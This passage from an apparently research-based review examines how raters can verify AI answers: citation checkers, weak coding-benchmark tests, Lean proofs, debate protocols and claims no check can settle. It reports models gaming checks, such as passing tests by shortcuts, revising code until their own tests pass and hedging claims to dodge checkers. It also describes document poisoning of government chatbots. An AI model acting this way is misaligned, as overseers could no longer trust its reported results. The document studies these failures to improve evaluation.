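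The guarantee fails when the new unsupported citations are harder to detect than the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using irrelevant passages from the same paper as the claim, which were easy to reject. With that threshold, the checker caught 90% of similar passages, as guaranteed, but only 37% when tested on 71 SciFact claims paired with passages that were on topic but contradicted them. Resetting the threshold using these harder examples brought the catch rate back to 90%, but the checker then flagged about 46% of the citations in real AI answers, up from a few per cent.

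Training a model against the checker could cause the same failure. The model might learn to produce unsupported citations that pass the checker, and these would no longer resemble the citations used to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### What a model's "verified" label is worth

Unlike an exact match, a model's "verified" label means only that the citation is probably good. The probability depends on the system that wrote the citation.

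In the example with 1,000 citations, 20 of the 830 that passed were unsupported, or 2.4%, compared with 10% of all the citations. A rater is therefore much better off trusting the label than trusting every citation. Even so, if errors are independent, an answer with 30 verified citations is slightly more likely than not to contain an unsupported one. The label is less reliable for systems that cite less accurately. If half of a system's 1,000 citations were unsupported, which is within the range that audits have reported, the same checker would pass 450 of the 500 good citations and 100 of the 500 bad ones, so 18% of the verified citations would be unsupported.

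A missing label is weak evidence too. In the original example, 53% of the flagged citations were good, so a rater who rejected every claim without a label would reject more sound claims than unsound ones. If the rater is a model that follows the labels, like the judge in Khan and colleagues' relabelling test, the checker's mistakes carry over into the ratings.

A developer can reduce the damage from checker errors by labelling exact matches and model judgements differently, and by showing raters the passage behind each judgement. Raters can then treat a flag as a reason to read the source. They should also read a random sample of the citations that passed, because reading only the flagged ones won't reveal how many bad citations the checker missed.

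## Executable tests and machine-checked proofs as evidence

A citation checker has to judge what a passage means, and careful readers may disagree with its judgment. If an answer is a computer program or a formal proof, the rater can test the program or check the proof by machine and get a pass or fail. But a passing test shows only that the program behaved correctly on the inputs tried. Recent re-examinations of programs that had passed a well-known coding benchmark rejected up to a third of them. A checked proof shows only that a formal statement follows from its axioms, so someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the claim made in prose.

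### A wrong function that passes three tests

Suppose a user wants a function that takes two lists of numbers and returns the numbers they share, in order and without repeats. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a wrong answer from ChatGPT that works roughly like this:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
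```

The second line finds the shared numbers and sorts them. The third converts the sorted list to a set and back, which can undo the sorting because Python sets are unordered.

| First list | Second list | Correct result | Function's result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Pass |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | Pass |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | Pass |
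| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 | Fail |

The first three tests are reasonable, since they include an empty list and numbers that need sorting, but the function passes them by luck. The standard version of Python orders a very small set of whole numbers by their remainders after division by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order. But 8 has a remainder of 0, so it comes out before 1 and 6.

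The three passing tests come from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks with about ten tests each. Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, which used ChatGPT to write difficult inputs, automatically altered them to produce many more, and compared each program's results with those of a correct solution. With an average of 764 tests per task, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the expanded ones.

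Most of the extra tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also selected about 16 tests per task, partly by keeping those that had caught other models' mistakes, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on them. A rater who doesn't know what the tests check therefore learns little from how many a program has passed. The expected results can also be wrong. In HumanEval, 18 of the reference solutions had defects, including one that rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because its author had left out some brackets.

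### Patches to real software

Developers now test coding agents on much larger tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent reads a description of the problem and writes a patch, a change to the project's code. The benchmark then runs hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they made that fix, so a patch could break another part of the project and still pass.

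*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The patch had to pass a database password to another program as text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches don't. The benchmark tested only the password "secret", which is already text, so all 25 passed. They would fail if the password were a number.

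Yu and colleagues looked for such gaps by having a language model write tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that the 30 top-ranked agents had submitted and the benchmark had accepted. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

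A newer model had similar problems. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave the 500 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. An AI auditor then tried to write a test that the model's patch would fail and the developers' fix would pass. The audit overturned about 134 of the 425 passing patches, which lowered the model's pass rate to 58.2%.

The table compares four re-examinations of the benchmark. UTBoost is an earlier set of added tests, which Yu and colleagues ran on the same patches as their own tests. PatchDiff is the tool from the 2025 study of "solved issues". Its figures come from Wu, Feng and colleagues' 2026 review of 33 studies, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*.

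| Stronger check | Passing patches examined | Patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) |
| All of the project's own tests (PatchDiff study) | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| Tests by Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Search for differences from the developers' fix (Ma and colleagues) | 425 | 134 (31.5%) |

The first and third rows cover the same patches, so a low rejection rate may only mean that the new tests are also weak. The last row probably overstates the share of wrong patches, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix in ways that don't matter. PatchDiff also looked for differences from the developers' fixes and found them in 260 of its 877 patches. The researchers examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but they couldn't decide about the other 51, and running more tests doesn't help when nobody has specified what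 the program should do.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also be too strict. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the tests by Yu and colleagues required details specific to the developers' fix. The researchers corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding those tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15% of the accepted patches.

Strict tests have been a bigger problem for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier advice to use the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 tasks. In 141 of them, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. One task told agents to use a folder's name, which was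 "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". An agent that followed the instructions failed, and a model trained on that test would have received no reward for a correct program.

To check each repair, Dan and colleagues asked a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, to write a program from the new instructions. They kept the repair only if that program passed the tests. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in the revised benchmark.

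Dan and colleagues listed insufficient tests as the main fault in only 34 tasks, including one whose tests accepted a function that always returned "false". But reading a set of tests may be a poor way to find its gaps. In 9.4% of tasks in OpenAI's audit, engineers most often chose incomplete testing as the problem, while AI reviewers chose it in 4.1%. Yu and colleagues used wrong patches to look for gaps in the tests of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points under the new tests. Some of that drop may be due to new tests that were too strict, since the hand inspection Yu and colleagues describe covered only SWE-bench Verified.

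Models also sometimes pass tests without doing the task. One frontier model solved 351 tasks by a shortcut, but only 237 of those still passed after Dan and colleagues blocked the shortcut.

### When an AI writes the tests

A coding agent often writes its own tests and reports that they pass. Passing them is weaker evidence than passing hidden tests, because an agent that misunderstands the request can build the same mistake into both the program and its tests. It can also revise the program until the tests pass.

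Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which a tool used a language model to generate tests from each problem description. Two models, both now old, could revise their patches after seeing the test results. The researchers then ran an evaluation that the models hadn't seen.

| Model | Stage | Passed the generated tests | Of these, failed the hidden evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
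| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First attempt | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | First attempt | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision gave each model 22 more patches that passed the generated tests, but the number that also passed the hidden evaluation rose by only 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o. The tests still helped improve the programs, but a pass was weaker evidence once the models had revised their work to pass them.

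*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well agents' tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. The usual standard for a new test is that it fails on the faulty program and passes on the developers' fix. Wu and colleagues report that the best of the 12 agents met this standard on 59.3% of tasks, but its tests accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one in the sample on only 9.2%. The second measure is demanding, because one mistake on any patch fails the whole task. Even so, a rater shouldn't assume that tests that accept one known solution will accept other correct ones.

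### What reviewers see that tests miss

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the decisions of four developers who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects. The developers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, The Decoder reports, and would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The rejected patches weren't necessarily wrong, since a maintainer can reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the project. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they couldn't revise their work after feedback as a human developer would.

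Reviewers also disagree with each other. In an older experiment that Wu and colleagues summarize, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five people judging each one. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62%. None of these studies compared reviewers who were given tests with reviewers who weren't, so they can't show how much tests improve a rater's judgement. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment does show that raters who write a few simple tests of their own can still be misled.

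### Demonstrating a fault

One failing run disproves the claim that a program always works, so a rater can give more weight to a demonstrated fault than to many passing tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies this idea to SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. When AI reviewers suspected that a passing patch was wrong, they had to confirm it with a counterexample, a case in which the patch gives the wrong result. The researchers turned these counterexamples into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. They kept only tests passed by the developers' fix and by every patch that the reviewers hadn't marked as wrong.

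Running a counterexample shows what the program does, but someone must still decide what it should have done. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches that the AI reviewers had marked as wrong. One agreed with the AI reviewers on 10 of them, and the other agreed on 12.

Crashes are easier to judge, because a program usually shouldn't crash, whatever its purpose. One tool in the review by Wu and colleagues checks patches only for crashes and memory errors, and it rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labelled wrong. But a crash doesn't always mean the patch is wrong. In one case, a correct patch exposed an older, unrelated fault elsewhere in the program.

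A company that receives many AI-written reports of security flaws could require each report to include an input that triggers the flaw, and run that input on an isolated copy of the software. A report of an imaginary flaw would then fail however convincing it sounded. Triggering the flaw wouldn't show how serious it was or whether an attacker could reach it in normal use. The rule could also exclude a real flaw if the person reporting it couldn't trigger it reliably.

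### What a proof checker checks

A proof can cover every possible input, which no ordinary set of tests can do. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write programs and mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean* that users have to trust the kernel, but the proof can come from an untrusted source. A rater therefore doesn't need to follow a proof's argument or trust the model that wrote it.

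De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, describes in the talk *Lean* how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a data compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

A machine-checked proof is evidence only for the exact statement it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its type for natural numbers, which includes zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but no valid proof of it can exist.

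That mistake would come to light when somebody tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wrote "there are numbers for which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ" instead of saying that this holds for all positive numbers. The example 1³ + 1³ ≠ 1³ would prove it. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but a reader who saw only the label "Fermat's Last Theorem, checked in Lean" would wrongly believe that Lean had checked a proof of the theorem itself.

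### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It withdrew three the next day, as *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

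None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena. Lean would have rejected a formal proof that depended on the false step, so checking should prevent this kind of error. But three withdrawals are too few to compare the reliability of papers with and without code.

Code that accompanies a paper also may not prove the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. A reader who assumed it did would make the same mistake as a rater who accepts a quotation about patients over 75 as support for a claim about everyone.

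A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a short formal statement with the paper. The comparison is much harder when the statement depends on ideas that Lean's standard library doesn't yet define. In November 2026, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of extra code. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, needed about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on that list.

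The author considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly. If a definition accidentally left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because including groups that don't belong on the list could make the theorem easier to prove.

Somebody also has to run the checker, which may take more than an ordinary computer. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after the company provided access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug that affected the soundness of its kernel. De Moura points out that users don't have to rely on a single checker, since they can export proofs and check them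 with separate software.

### Proving that a program does what the user wants

For a program, the formal statement is a specification of what the program must do. Ma and colleagues give an example from the chart-drawing library matplotlib, which was cutting off parts of some histograms. Their specification requires every point to lie inside the chart's boundary and each side of the boundary to touch a point. Without the second condition, a program that always drew an enormous boundary could pass. The proof also relies on axioms about existing functions that the new code calls. If one of those axioms is false, the proof may not apply to the real software.

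Ma and colleagues wrote specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using the developers' fixes as a guide. They then measured how much different kinds of help improved Claude Opus 4.8's results on the hidden tests, reporting the improvements as ranges across three systems for checking proofs.

| What the model had | Tasks that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The problem description | 85.0% |
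| The description, with instructions to write and verify its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The description and the location of the code to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

Giving the model a correct specification helped it a great deal, and only part of the gain came from learning which code to change. Writing its own specification didn't help, although the model could usually prove that its code met that specification. In a separate test, AI auditors accepted only 56% of the model's specifications. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was omitting some of the behaviour the task required, often by covering too few of the functions involved.

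A rater who relied on the proof alone wouldn't notice that omission. The model's specification failed the audit for 92% of the tasks it failed and 51% of those it completed. The auditors are language models and can make mistakes, but they hadn't seen the patches or their test results. Ma and colleagues conclude that the hard part is turning an informal request into a complete specification. A rater who accepts a proof as evidence has to check that the model did this correctly.

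## Claims that quotes, links and tests cannot settle

A computer can check a proof only after someone has stated exactly what it should prove. Many useful claims are not that exact, and others cannot be settled by any single passage or test. The measured share of such claims ranges from about a fifth of the claims in AI-written financial memos to more than a third of the sentences in one chatbot's answers. Models may learn to leave out useful conclusions if raters give these claims no credit, or to exploit raters' judgement if raters rely on it instead.

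### When no single passage gives the answer

Some conclusions are only implicit in a text. Suppose a story describes a widow who sets the table for two every evening, and a model answers that she hasn't accepted her husband's death. The model can split this conclusion into smaller claims that quotes can support, such as when he died and how she sets the table. An opponent can quote evidence of another reason for the second place setting, such as a lodger. The rater still has to judge whether the quotes together support the conclusion. Implicit answers contributed to 14% of the wrong verdicts in the debates that Khan and colleagues ran.

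A claim such as "most studies find that the drug works" draws on many sources, and a rater won't read a quote from each of 200 papers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows how random sampling can help. Suppose a model says that two-thirds of the papers are sound and support the claim, when no more than half are. The model has then wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers in favour. Checking one paper picked at random from the two-thirds has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing the error (1/6 ÷ 2/3), and checking ten has about a 94% chance.

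Sampling tests the papers on the list, but it can't show that the list is complete or that studies with disappointing results were ever published. Rasheed and colleagues point out that search tools often match papers by topic, so they return papers that mention a treatment and a symptom whether or not the treatment worked. A summary can also be wrong even when the results are accurate. In one of their examples, an automated research system called The AI Scientist ran an experiment meant to make training cheaper. The experiment achieved higher accuracy at a higher cost, but the system's paper reported improved training efficiency.

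Claims that something is absent are also hard to settle, because no passage can prove them, although a single one can disprove them. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, checked memos that AI agents had written from company filings. A memo about Home Depot said in three places that the company hadn't disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. OpenAI's Codex, which wrote this memo, made 132 false statements of this kind, a third of all its claims that the filings contradicted. Two of the other three agents made none.

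The usual substitute for direct evidence that something doesn't exist is a documented search, which lists the sources and search terms so that others can repeat it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the thing exists, and the search would find it 80% of the time if it did. Finding nothing raises the probability that it doesn't exist from 50% to 83%. If the search would find it only 30% of the time, the probability rises to 59%. Often nobody knows how likely the search was to find it. Rasheed and colleagues report that The AI Scientist presented a standard training technique as new because its keyword search didn't connect different names for the same idea.

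A list of examples cannot prove that something is always true, though a single counterexample can disprove it. Rewarding an opponent for finding counterexamples helps, but outside mathematics and programming, the claim remains unsettled if the opponent finds none.

### When the evidence stops short of the claim

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a public health report which said that people with two COVID-19 vaccinations had a lower risk of death than people with one or none. A reader can recompute the death rates from the data, but the rates alone can't show that vaccination caused the difference, because the groups may also have differed in age or health. To support a causal claim, the evidence must include a randomized trial or a comparison that adjusts for those differences. The rater then needs expertise to judge whether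 the comparison was fair.

Nguyen-Truong and colleagues also watched 22 people check an article with several tools, including an AI fact-checker and a chart builder. People trusted the AI more when the tools gave matching results. That trust could be misplaced when the claim is causal, because tools that use the same dataset can all show a correlation without showing its cause.

No evidence can settle a forecast when the model makes it. If a memo predicts that a company's profits will recover next year, this year's filings can't contradict it. Luo and colleagues found that some memos presented later events as established facts, and that their checker tended to label such claims unresolved instead of wrong.

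A developer can record a forecast as a probability and score it later. One common penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Claiming certainty would raise the expected penalty to 0.30, so an honest forecast scores better on average. But one outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and the score may arrive years after training ends.

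Advice and value judgements may never get a score. A travel answer might advise visitors to use public transport instead of renting a car. The rater can check the fares and journey times behind the advice, and an opposing model can make the case for a car, but neither can determine how much a particular traveller values saving money over saving an hour. If the model states the goal it has assumed, the user can reject the advice when that goal is wrong.

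### Evidence that raters can't see or shouldn't trust

An experienced mechanic may recognize a failing bearing by its sound without being able to say what gave it away. A model trained on millions of examples may have similar knowledge that it can't support with quotes. Raters can test such a model on past cases with known outcomes and credit its new claims according to its record, though new cases may differ from old ones. When the evidence is private, someone with permission to see it can sometimes check it, but outsiders have to trust that checker. *VeriFact* (2025), for example, compares AI-written clinical text with the patient's own health record.

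Very new or obscure facts may have no accessible source yet. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) examined 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims the checker confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, while the share it found false stayed below 2%. That left more than 40% of claims about the most obscure subjects unsettled. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model wasn't making more false claims about those subjects. But a checker needs evidence to find a claim false, so the unsettled claims could include many errors.

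In other cases the rater has a source, but the source is wrong. *RAGShield* (2026) deals with people who plant altered figures in the documents that government chatbots search. Someone might change $15,000 to $15,500 and add a phrase about an annual adjustment. A quote from the altered page would pass an exact-match check, and a model judging support would rate the claim as supported. The proposed defence extracts the figure and compares it with a separate registry, which the misleading phrase can't influence. This defence depends on someone keeping the registry correct. If the amount really had increased and the registry was outdated, the defence would reject the right figure.

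Most unreliable sources are not the result of sabotage. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audited Reddit Answers, which builds its answers from users' comments. Two automatic checkers agreed that 8.7% of 2,000 claims had no support, and at least one flagged 31.1%. Even a claim that passes both checks may repeat a commenter's mistake. Published papers can be unreliable too. Rasheed and colleagues cite more than 11,300 retractions by 2024 that resulted from investigations of fraudulent papers at Hindawi, a journal publisher.

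Raters can score the source separately by checking retraction lists, its record of accuracy and whether other sources independently reached the same conclusion. This would give an anonymous comment less weight, but it wouldn't catch a new error in a good journal.

### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Splitting a conclusion into smaller claims works only if someone can find the false claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* recounts that Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can prevent this with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw neither side can find.

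Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater says it is prime anyway, divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but identifying it would mean factoring the number, which can take an impractical amount of computing. The honest debater therefore knows the argument is flawed but can't show where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose in earlier experiments, though the questions weren't designed to produce them.

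Checking a few steps of a long argument doesn't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a rater who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it, and otherwise can't tell the argument from a sound one.

Judging time isn't the main obstacle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with s components can compute the answer, a judge needs to read at most log(s) + 3 bits of a suitable debate, or about 23 bits for a million components. But this counts only what the judge reads, and a debater still has to find the flaw before directing the judge to it.

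In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in response, the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover splits the claim into parts, and the estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover earns points by showing that an estimate is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't improve on those estimates, so the dishonest argument earns very little.

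But an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. The protocol therefore accepts only stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts create only limited doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this with a number, ρ. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing.

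| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds of many studies support the claim, and a majority is enough | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim, and a majority is enough | 50 |
| A chain of 100 steps, all of which must be true | 100 |

The last two values follow from the definition. In both arguments a single error overturns the conclusion, so a 2% or 1% doubt about each part can be enough to leave the conclusion unsupported. Long chains of reasoning are often like this. The protocol rejects even a correct argument if the prover can find only unstable ways to make it, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Experts can also miss a flaw in a long argument. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and fixed.

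The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* lets the opponent either show that an argument is too fragile or pick one of its parts at random to debate next. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim that the judge can recognize. About 190 runs would raise that chance to 95%, whereas splitting a claim into 99 parts three times produces about 970,000 small claims to check. The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

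These proofs treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead allows for checks that pass a false claim and people who carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees require limits on how often each happens, and whoever uses the method has to supply those limits.

### How common these claims are

For *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators sort sentences from 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. After the researchers removed fragments and ambiguous sentences, 63% of those left contained a checkable factual claim. The others included opinions, advice, speculation, interpretations, general statements and introductions to lists.

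The 63% overstates how much of the text a rater could check, because a sentence counted if any part of it was checkable. In one sentence, for example, an explosion spins a neutron star at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, and only the number is checkable. Automatic tools also differ in what they count as a factual claim. One found a claim in 40% of the sentences and another in 99%. A checker using the second tool would try to verify opinions and might mark them as unsupported. Users also often want more than facts. Only 19.3% of the requests in Search Arena were simple factual lookups.

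Luo and colleagues counted claims instead of sentences. Their four agents wrote 1,440 memos containing 77,272 claims. A program then compared the claims with the official documents the agents had used.

| Agent | Outside factual checking | Checkable but unresolved | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 19.1% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude | 8.4% | 10.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek | 9.7% | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen | 10.6% | 6.7% | 1.2% |

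Each agent's memos had three to eight times as many unresolved claims as contradicted ones. If even a tenth of the unresolved claims were false, the total number of known errors would rise by about half. Between 37% and 41% of each agent's memos already contained at least one contradicted claim.

Causal claims are also common. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) kept 1,183 of 4,392 claims (27%) from one fact-checking dataset because they involved causal relations, though the cause may not have been in dispute in every one.

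Fact-checking contests give some idea of which types of claim are harder to check. In *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), systems did slightly better at confirming that someone had said certain words than at other tasks, and slightly worse at deciding whether a person or organization held a certain position, which often requires inference from indirect evidence. Many of the best systems had trouble with numerical claims, which *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) also describes as harder for language models. In a 2026 contest with claims about images, the weaker systems struggled with causal claims, although the test had few of them.

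The gaps in the 2024 contest were small, but contests probably understate the difficulty. Their organizers need claims with a known verdict, so they leave out most claims that nobody can settle.

The same limit helps to explain why, in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was right about 78.8% of claims worded as opinions but 64.8% of those worded as facts. The study tested five older models, including GPT-4o, on 61,514 claims in 30 languages without giving them any evidence. Professional fact-checkers had given a verdict on every claim, so the "opinions" weren't pure value judgements. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models relied on tone and plausibility, which may work better on opinionated language.

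### No credit, ordinary judgement or a separate label

A rater who gives no credit to uncheckable claims protects against persuasive but invented ones. The argument against this rule assumes that some true and useful claims can't pass any available check, that models can choose which claims to make, that training favours answers with higher scores, and that nothing else in the score rewards the claims the rule ignores. If all of this holds, training will push models towards whatever they can easily quote, even when the user needs a judgement or a synthesis.

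The last premise depends on how developers calculate the score. Suppose an answer has four supported claims, and the model could add a useful conclusion that no source states. Adding it leaves the score unchanged if the score is the total number of supported claims, but lowers it from 1 to 0.8 if the score is the average per claim. DR Tulu's citation reward is mostly an average of this kind, although it gives full marks to an uncited claim that the judge classifies as needing no citation. A separate reward for usefulness could also make adding the conclusion worthwhile.

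*Verifiable by Construction* offers indirect evidence that strict rules favour some kinds of writing. When GPT-5.4 mini made clinical claims of fewer than 25 words, its quotes fully supported 77.2% of them by the strict measure, compared with 51.5% of claims with 35 words or more. GPT-4.1 mini's rate also fell, from 44.2% to 26.2%, but GPT-5 mini's hardly changed. A model could therefore raise its score by writing shorter claims, perhaps by dropping useful qualifications. GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA also suggest that strict rules favour some answers, since the model could quote a slogan to support a false answer when it had nothing to quote for the truthful one. But neither result comes from training one model with the rule and another without it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

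Defenders of the rule can reply that saying nothing is better than making an unsupported claim. The results from Saju and colleagues allow a rough calculation, because their models could decline to give a verdict.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.9% | 25.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 15.2% | 43.0% |

GPT-4o gave about 10 fewer wrong verdicts per 100 claims, but also about 16 fewer right ones. Its caution was worthwhile only if a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. That seems likely for medical dosages and less likely for holiday suggestions. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of declining to answer.

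Using ordinary judgement for claims that cannot be checked lets answers include useful conclusions. But if raters rely on tone and plausibility when they have no evidence, models can again learn to sound plausible without being right, as they did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

Giving uncheckable claims their own label avoids treating them as either true or false. *VeriFact* marks some claims "not addressed", and the checker in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) can label factual statements, causal claims and steps of reasoning "not verifiable". Luo and colleagues also separate claims that are outside factual checking from claims that the available evidence can't resolve. This distinction is useful because a better search may resolve the second kind of claim but not the first, which includes value judgements.

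Automatic checkers aren't yet good at applying such labels. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), all the systems scored close to zero on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Models could also exploit a label that excuses claims from checking. Metropolitansky and Larson's tool found nothing to verify in a sentence saying a treatment "could revolutionize transplantation", so a model might avoid scrutiny by adding "could" to a doubtful claim.

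A developer could make this less attractive by giving labelled claims a small, separate score for usefulness and requiring the model to state the facts and assumptions behind them. Raters would check the facts as usual and use their own judgement only for the rest. The rule could also vary by subject. Ando and Harada asked people which of two sentences needed a citation more, and the respondents chose medical sentences over every other type, by up to 76% to 24%. A rater could reasonably refuse credit for an unsupported medical claim and still give some to unsupported travel advice.
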